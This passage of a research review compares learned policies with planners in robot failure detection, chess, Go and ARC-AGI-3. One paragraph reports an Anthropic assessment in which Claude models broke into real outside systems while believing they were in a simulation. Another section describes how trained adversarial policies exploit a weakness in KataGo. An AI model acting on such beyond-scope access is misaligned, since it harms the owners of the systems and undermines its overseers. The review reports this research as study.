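| Surgical monitor, by Huang and colleagues | 95.6% of failures detected, with false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs | 0.98 seconds after the failure began, on average |

These results come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The FAIL-Detect figures are averages of the best-scoring version in each test, so a user who had to choose a version in advance would probably get slightly worse results. When Huang and colleagues trained their monitor four times, it detected 93.4 per cent of failures on average, with 4.7 per cent false alarms. They caused 230 of their 320 test failures deliberately, for example by forcing the gripper open. The delay of about a second was measured only for the failures that the monitor caught. In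 that time, an instrument moving at one centimetre per second would travel another centimetre.

A failure detector is more useful if it indicates what went wrong. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) split a policy's internal activity into separate features and labelled those that reliably occur with a recognisable fact. If a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too soon. The detector reports early closing if the "about to close" feature is active and the "near the bowl" feature is not.

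To check that the policy used these features, Ahmed and colleagues forced them on one at a time. For 12 of 14 movement features, the arm then moved in the named direction on at least 92 per cent of steps, up from 25 per cent or less. In a test with the policy π0.5, the named features gave an AUROC of 99.1 per cent and half as many false alarms as the full internal activity, which gave an AUROC of 98.8 per cent.

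A planner can detect some of its own failures by comparing its predictions with what happens. In *Learning to Bridge the Gap*, Li, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave a simulated robot a planner that predicts the effect of each action and reports that it is stuck if the effect doesn't appear. On its way to a light switch, the robot tried to move right but was blocked by a door, because the planner's model contained no doors. After training, a learned policy took over at such points, opened the door and called the planner again. This check needs no statistical threshold, but it detects only failures that contradict the model's predictions.

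### A clock with no sensors

Researchers commonly count a failure as detected if the alarm goes off at any point in the failed run, a rule stated in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026). *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan et al., 2026) showed that this rule can credit a detector just for waiting, because many tests stop a run when it succeeds but let a failing run continue to the time limit. In one pair of runs in which a real robot pushed a chair, the successful run ended at step 16 and the failed run at step 48. A timer that raises an alarm at step 24, with no camera or other sensor, classifies both correctly.

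The researchers tested such a clock with the same procedure as FIPER, an existing detector. The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of five tasks, scoring 97.1 per cent to FIPER's 71.2 on one of them. In a new experiment with 816 runs, changing only the rule for ending a run raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 50 to 96.5 per cent. The problem could be widespread, because in 21 of 25 published sets of test runs, the length of the run alone could have given a balanced accuracy of at least 76 per cent.

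When the score also rewarded early warnings, the clock lost its advantage and never did significantly better than FIPER. A stricter test compares only runs still in progress at the same moment, which the clock can't tell apart. A quarter of the way through, FIPER's balanced accuracy was between 53 and 67 per cent on the four tasks with enough runs to measure. *SAFE* cut simulated runs of the same task to the same length to guard against the clock effect, which makes its figure of 78 per cent more credible.

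Li, Fan and colleagues also measured how much the camera images added. In 1,248 runs of two simulated tasks, a detector that used images had an AUROC just 0.35 percentage points higher than one that used only the robot's state and actions. They had decided in advance that a useful gain would be two points. The actions come from a policy that has seen the images, so they may already contain some of the visual information.

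### When language models guess

Language models can decline to answer, which gives a rough test of whether they recognise what they don't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses on factual questions that it can't answer correctly. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 per cent of them. Its earlier *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives rates of 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

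The guessing rate doesn't measure how many questions a model gets right. Suppose model A answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses on 59 per cent of the other 100, giving 59 wrong answers. Model B answers 400 correctly and guesses on 11 per cent of the other 600, giving 66 wrong answers. Model B has a much lower guessing rate, but 14 per cent of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with 6 per cent for model A. A model can also lower its rate by declining questions that it would have got right. The test covers only facts, whereas an agent also needs to recognise when an action is beyond its competence.

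Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Although they could reason explicitly about their situation, Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

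### What a warning is worth

A correct warning helps only if it comes early enough and leads to a safe alternative. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested this by saving a simulated robot's complete state every few steps, then trying different responses from each saved state to see whether any would succeed at least half the time. In 14 of 66 failed runs by the policy OpenVLA-OFT, letting the policy continue met this threshold from at least one saved state. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, releases any object it is holding and backs away before the policy resumes, raised the number to 34. In the other 32 runs, neither response met the threshold from any saved state, however early the warning.

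The last chance to recover also came early, typically around step 64 of 220 in the 34 recoverable runs. One monitor, which raises an alarm when the arm stops making progress, did not go off until step 133 on average.

The robot could instead stop and start again, but even a low rate of false alarms cancels the benefit. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues gave each restart a penalty of one unit and weighted time so that a typical successful run of 97 steps added 0.1 units. A failed run of 220 steps then adds about 0.23 units and needs a restart anyway, so a perfect detector that stopped it immediately would save only the 0.23. About 137 of 1,000 runs fail, so the detector would save 31 units in total. Each false alarm adds about 1.24 units, mostly for the needless restart, so 25 false alarms among the 863 successful runs, or 2.9 per cent, would cancel the saving. This break-even rate ranged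 from 2.0 to 3.3 per cent, depending on the policy and the timing of the false alarms.

Most of the real monitors exceeded that limit. One modelled on *SAFE* had a threshold meant to keep false alarms at 5 per cent, but its rate was 26.5 per cent on tasks it hadn't trained on. In the main tests, no monitor clearly did better than never intervening. But the calculation includes only time and restarts. If a failure could injure a patient, stopping early would be worth far more, and a hospital could accept many more false alarms.

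The choice of response also made a large difference. When the same alarms triggered the scripted recovery instead of a restart, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13. But when the researchers added strong noise to the robot's movements, fewer failures were recoverable with the script (41 of 87) than if the policy simply continued (51 of 87). For the hospital robot, stopping to call a porter is safe in an empty corridor, but not in front of a lift that an emergency team needs.

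## How policies and planners compare in unfamiliar situations

An agent can't stop and call for help whenever something is new, so it also matters how well it does when it carries on. A situation can be new in several ways. The hospital robot might start in an unfamiliar corridor, or find that builders have moved a wall. The staff might give it a different destination. The lift might now require a badge, or a porter might begin racing the robot to the junction.

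A planner can handle a new destination with the world model it already has, but a new rule makes a learned world model wrong until somebody updates it. Experiments on unfamiliar situations have reached different conclusions partly because they changed different things.

### Chess with a new start or a new goal

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, used behaviour cloning to train a chess policy with about 270 million parameters. Without searching, it predicts the move that Stockfish would choose in a given position, and nothing prevents it from choosing an illegal move. The researchers removed 2.5 million of the roughly 528 million training positions, all those that can arise only after a pawn has been promoted to another piece. The training data therefore contained no position in which one side had three queens,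 or two bishops on squares of the same colour.

They then gave it 1,000 puzzles with ordinary positions and 1,000 with positions of the kind they had removed. It found the whole solution in 58.8 per cent of the familiar puzzles and 54.7 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. Luck could explain a gap that small, but the unfamiliar puzzles should have been easier because their solutions were slightly shorter, at 3.4 moves on average compared with 3.7.

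Other tests used single positions and checked whether the policy's move was legal and whether it matched Stockfish's first choice.

| Positions | What was new | Legal moves | Matches with Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | Nothing | 100% | 56.3% |
| Games with extra queens or other pieces | Number of pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Games with two bishops on the same colour | Combination of pieces | 97.6% | 30.6% |
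| Chess960 starting positions | Order of the back row | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Invented positions with up to 15 knights and four rooks | Almost everything | 90.2% | 2.0% |

A mismatch isn't always a mistake, because several first moves may be equally good at the start of a game. The failure is clearer in the last row, where the policy usually moved the knights legally but almost never found the best move.

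Whole games are a better test of strength. Mészáros and colleagues entered the policy in three tournaments, each with five weakened engines, and every pair of players played 100 games. In standard chess and Chess960, the engines were Stockfish at its five lowest skill levels, which add noise to its search. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row but keeps the rules and goal of ordinary chess. Horde changes much more. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything White has. Stockfish can't play Horde, so the researchers used Fairy-Stockfish, an engine that supports chess variants.

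The ratings in each tournament average zero, so they can only be compared within a column.

| Player | Standard chess | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine, level 4 | 205 | 240 | 384 |
| Engine, level 3 | 114 | 169 | 239 |
| Engine, level 2 | −27 | 14 | 10 |
| Engine, level 1 | −126 | −86 | −61 |
| Engine, level 0 | −253 | −227 | −223 |
| Policy | 88 (third) | −110 (fifth) | −350 (sixth) |
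| Policy's legal moves | 99.92% | 99.36% | 95.96% |

The policy rated 105 points above the average of the five engines in standard chess, but 132 points below it in Chess960. Its expected score against an engine of average strength therefore fell from about 65 to 32 per cent. The test was also milder than a full game of Chess960, because full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides, and by then the pieces had begun to leave their unusual starting squares.

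In Horde, the policy won 31 of its 250 games as White. It won 45 of 250 as Black, according to the sum of the results in the paper's table. The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but that is the total for both colours. The policy probably won as often as it did with Black because capturing pieces is also a good habit in ordinary chess. It chose legal moves 96 per cent of the time, but if errors are independent, about four games in five would include at least one illegal choice within 40 moves.

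The Horde result is an unfair comparison between learning and planning because the engine had the rules, while the policy's input had no place for the new rule that Black wins by capturing every pawn. Chess960 is more informative because the moves and the goal stay the same as in standard chess. The policy therefore already had most of what it needed, but its performance still dropped relative to engines that calculate afresh in every position.

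On Lichess, where the policy played people and other programs, its ratings were 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960, higher than 48.5 and 42.9 per cent of players respectively. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also depend on memorised openings and familiar patterns, so the new layout in Chess960 handicapped them as well as the policy. In Horde, the policy's rating was 1178, higher than only 8.4 per cent of players. The researchers couldn't control who played the policy, so these ratings are rougher than the tournament results.

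### Policies and a planner with the same recordings

Stockfish has exact rules and decades of engineering behind it. A comparison is fairer if the planner has to learn its world model from the same data as the policy. For the simulated dot that moves between two rooms, Sobal and colleagues gave the same reward-free recordings to their planner and to five methods for training policies.

In one version of the test, the recordings were plentiful and many passed through the doorway between the rooms. In another, each recording stayed inside a single room, but the dot still had to reach a goal in the other room. This required combining pieces of behaviour that appeared only in separate recordings.

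| Method | Reached the goal with good recordings | Reached the goal when no recording used the doorway |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning with a goal as input | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| Three other policies with a goal as input | 89.3–96.4% | 14.7–26.3% |
| HILP, a policy that learns directions | 100% | 100% |
| Planner | 79.6% | 34.4% |

The planner came last when the recordings were good. Sobal and colleagues suggest that it gained less from skilled movement because it was learning what actions do, not which actions to take. It did better than most of the policies when the recordings avoided the doorway, but HILP beat it easily. HILP learns a representation in which the distance between two situations reflects the number of steps between them, then learns to move in any direction within that representation. It therefore doesn't need a recording of each complete journey. This suggests that a better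 policy can provide some of the flexibility people expect from planning.

The methods ranked differently again when they were tested in new mazes. The dot now had momentum and moved through small mazes on a four-by-four grid. The agents trained on recordings of random movements in 5, 10, 20 or 40 mazes and were tested in others. Only the planner reliably reached the goal, even when it had trained on just five mazes. As the test mazes became less like the training mazes, every policy, including HILP, got worse, but the planner did not. All six methods succeeded in at least 97 per cent of trials when they trained and tested in a single maze, so the mazes weren't too hard in themselves.

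The planner's success in the mazes may not be due to planning alone. Sobal and colleagues built its world model from convolutions, which apply the same local calculation at every point of an image. This suits a world where walls work the same way everywhere, and it resembles the local rule that helped in the nine-cell maze of Young and colleagues. A policy with an equally suitable design might have done better. Sobal and colleagues also note that they tested only simple navigation and that robots may behave differently.

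### When planning adds little

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues also changed the layout of a maze, but found much less benefit from planning (*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2020). They studied MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a world model, a policy and a value function and combines all three in a tree search. They trained it on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a small version of Pac-Man and tested it in new mazes.

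Searching with the learned model improved the score in the new mazes only slightly, up to 125 simulations per move. With more simulations, the score dropped sharply. Searching with the game itself, which made every prediction exact, helped more, especially when the agent had trained on few mazes. But the score levelled off far below what training in the new mazes would have achieved, and it also fell at 3,125 simulations.

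An exact model wasn't enough because the search also depended on a policy and a value function learned in the old mazes. The policy suggested which moves to explore, and the value function estimated how good a position was when the search stopped there. If both are inaccurate in a new maze, the search explores poor moves and assigns the wrong values to the positions they lead to.

Hamrick and colleagues also measured how much planning contributed in eight familiar tasks, including Go, Sokoban and the control of a simulated humanoid. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the full program gets 100. An agent that searched during training but not when acting had a median score of about 90. One that looked only one step ahead in training, and also acted without searching, scored about 47. Searching during training therefore gave the policy most of the benefit of planning, as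 in amortized planning. The main exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, where searching when acting still mattered a lot.

These results are compatible with those of Sobal and colleagues. Their planner compared each predicted scene with a picture of the goal, so it didn't need a value function learned in the old mazes. They also compared it with separate policies that did badly in new layouts, whereas Hamrick and colleagues compared their planner with its own policy, which had already learned from planning. A planner works in a new situation only as well as the learned parts it relies on. For example, the robot planner of Zhang and colleagues relied on its vision-language model to find objects that had moved.

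Newer world models can be used for planning in unfamiliar environments to some extent. In *LaLa-World*, Song, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained one model on seven sets of simulated and real robot recordings, along with captioned images and videos. They then used it to plan in RoboCasa, a simulated robot environment left out of training. The planner succeeded in 40.6 per cent of reaching tasks and 46.9 per cent of placing tasks, compared with at most 37.5 and 34.4 per cent for earlier world models. In a familiar navigation task, it succeeded in 95.8 per cent of trials. They didn't test a policy with the same training on the RoboCasa tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether planning was the better choice there.

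### How a planner exploits errors in its model

More search can make an agent perform worse. A planner chooses the action with the best predicted result, and an action can have the best prediction either because it is good or because the model overestimates it. The more actions the planner compares, the more likely it is to find one that the model greatly overestimates. Researchers call this model exploitation.

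Suppose the hospital robot has a familiar route that takes 40 seconds, and its world model predicts this exactly. There are also n unfamiliar routes that all take 50 seconds. The model's predictions for these are right on average, but each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. An unfamiliar route looks faster than the familiar one if its prediction falls below 40 seconds, which has a probability of about 0.159. The chance that the planner chooses a slower route is therefore

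1 − 0.841ⁿ

The chance is 16 per cent with one unfamiliar route, 82 per cent with ten, and nearly 100 per cent with a hundred. The model is equally accurate in all three cases, but its errors are more likely to determine the outcome when there are more routes.

The same thing can happen with a value function even when the world model is perfect. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's usual search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action, however unlikely under the policy. Sokoban has five possible actions, so a five-step search rates each action once and picks the one with the highest value. The agent did much worse this way than when it simply followed its policy. The value function had been trained mostly on situations that the policy tended to reach, so its estimates for unlikely actions were less reliable, and one overestimate was enough to make the search choose a bad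 action. MuZero's usual search does less damage because the policy steers it away from most of those actions.

Another protection is to penalise uncertain predictions. If the robot adds 20 seconds to its prediction for every unfamiliar route, the chance of wrongly choosing one of ten slower routes falls from 82 to about 1 per cent. But if one unfamiliar route really takes 30 seconds, the penalty also cuts the robot's chance of rating it faster than the familiar route, from 84 to about 16 per cent. A cautious planner therefore misses more good routes and loses some of the advantage that planning was supposed to bring in unfamiliar situations.

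### A new opponent in Go

In Go, an opponent can deliberately look for these errors. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search looks ahead using the exact rules. The board, rules and goal were all standard, and only the opponent was new.

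Researchers trained an attacker against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo, using about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's own training. The attacker learned to create positions in which KataGo misjudges the danger to a large ring of its own stones. It is a weak player overall, and amateurs can beat it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped only one move before it lost the stones.

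*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developer added positions from the known attacks to its training. In the second, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training the program to resist it, for nine rounds. In the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the weakness came from the type of network. They then trained a new attacker against each defended program.

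The table shows how often attackers won as KataGo searched more. A "visit" is one step in which the search explores a continuation. KataGo is already superhuman with about 64 visits per move.

| Program | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | No search | 100% |
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Original KataGo | 1 million | 82% |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 72% |
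| Trained on attack positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on attack positions, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| Trained on more attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, against the same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| After nine rounds, against the attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer version | 65,536 | 78% |

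The original program lost every game when it relied on its policy alone, and it lost fewer as it searched more. But going from 4,096 to 10 million visits, about 2,400 times as much search, only reduced the attacker's wins from 97 to 72 per cent. With 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. The two largest searches were tested in only 50 games each, so the difference between the attacker's win rates against them, 82 and 72 per cent, could be luck.

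Against one attacker, by contrast, eight times as much search cut the losses from 81 to 4 per cent. The difference probably depends on whether the search can reach the disaster while there is still time to avoid it. When it can, the exact rules correct the network's mistake. Otherwise, the search has to rely on the network's mistaken estimate of who is winning.

The defences worked well against attackers the program had already faced. After training on the original attacker's positions, KataGo never lost to it, but new attackers found other versions of the same weakness. To a person, these versions look similar and are about equally easy to handle. The programs had apparently learned to handle particular shapes but not the general idea behind them. Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolutional networks as the only cause, since the transformer version had the same weakness. They suspect that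 self-play training is the cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself rarely faces positions that both players would avoid.

These are worst-case tests, since a trained opponent chose the unfamiliar situations. A moved wall or a new type of trolley is not designed to defeat the hospital robot, so its planner should do better than these results suggest. But an agent that deals with people who profit from its mistakes, such as one that trades or negotiates, may face situations more like the Go attacks.

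### When written reasoning helps or hurts

Researchers can roughly compare reacting with planning in language models by asking for answers either immediately or after written reasoning. Written reasoning helps when an answer depends on a long chain of steps, as in the tests where models without it failed after about six steps. But some tasks depend on a pattern that is hard to put into words.

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested models on tasks from psychology where people do worse if they have to explain their thinking. In one, the model saw strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to judge whether new strings followed them too. In another, it had to recognise a face, and in a third it had to learn labels that mostly followed a simple rule but had exceptions. Written reasoning lowered performance in all three. The largest drop was 36.3 percentage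 points, between GPT-4o answering immediately and OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons first. The models differ, so reasoning may not account for the whole drop.

A face or a string of letters may contain many weak cues, and a written explanation tends to reduce them to a few that are easy to describe. Similarly, a model that looks for a rule to explain a set of labels may keep returning to the same rule even though some labels are exceptions to it. But the parallel with people is limited, because Liu and colleagues also tried three other tasks in which verbal thinking harms people, and it either did not harm the models' results or improved them. Those models are now old, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

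These tasks were unfamiliar in a different way from a new maze, because the model had to learn a new pattern from examples and had no outcomes of actions to predict. Written reasoning also isn't always planning. A drop in scores on these tests is therefore evidence against putting everything into words, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent should compare the results of its actions.

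### Unfamiliar games on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark comes closer to testing agents in an unfamiliar situation. It puts a model into small interactive games without giving it the rules or the goal. Its developer, ARC Prize (2026), designed the games to reward efficient exploration, learning during play and working out the goal.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the benchmark appeared in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup.

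Planning may have contributed a lot to this. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the predecessor of GPT-6.2 turned each game into a compact set of logical rules, which it tracked in a shorthand it invented. Those rules served as a world model that it built while playing. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

The scores still don't measure planning alone, because memory affects them so much. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent for $26,000 on the standard setup, where the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 per cent for $19,000 on the adapted setup, which preserves its internal reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no frontier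 model on the leaderboard got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history.

A higher score could also come from better exploration, or from guessing the goal sooner. Some entrants also use other tools. The program that led ARC Prize's competition in June, for example, was a small language model that wrote and ran Python code as it played. Such code might simulate the game and compare moves, or only keep a record of the screen. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the team behind the program, Tufa Labs, won the final competition with 72.56 per cent.

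Success with one kind of novelty doesn't guarantee success with another. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, Thinking Machines' model Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, which consists of static puzzles that are new to the model but show all the evidence from the start. It scored 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of games where an agent has to act to get the evidence.

To measure how much planning contributes, researchers would need to run a model with and without the ability to compare predicted outcomes before it acts, while keeping its memory and exploration the same. Nobody knows how to prevent this comparison reliably in a language model, because the model may still plan when its written reasoning is switched off.

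### The comparison that is still missing

A clean experiment is possible with smaller agents. A policy and a planner would learn from the same recordings, using similar networks and the same amount of training computation. They would also need the same information, so the policy should receive as input any floor plan or description of a new rule that the planner gets.

A fair comparison should also give the policy and the planner the same amount of computation when they act. A policy given as much time as Sobal and colleagues' much slower planner could use a far larger network, or run its network many times before each move, as Guez and colleagues' Sokoban agents did. Without that control, it is hard to tell whether a planner does better because it predicts outcomes or because it computes for longer.

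The experiment should then change one thing at a time, first slightly and then more. The tests for the hospital robot might look like this.

| What changes | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The robot starts in a side corridor, facing the wall | Building, destination, rules |
| Layout | Builders close one corridor and open another | Destination, rules |
| Goal | The robot has to go to the laboratory | Building, rules |
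| Rules | The lift opens only after the robot shows a badge | Building, destination |
| Other agents | Porters start racing the robot to the junction | Building, destination, rules |

Distinguishing a 60 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one with reasonable confidence would take about 350 trials per agent for each kind of change. The planner should also run once with its learned world model and once with an exact simulator. If it fails with the learned model but succeeds with the simulator, the model's predictions caused the failure. If it still fails with the simulator, as happened in Hamrick and colleagues' mazes, the cause is how it chooses and scores its candidates, or a search that stops too soon.
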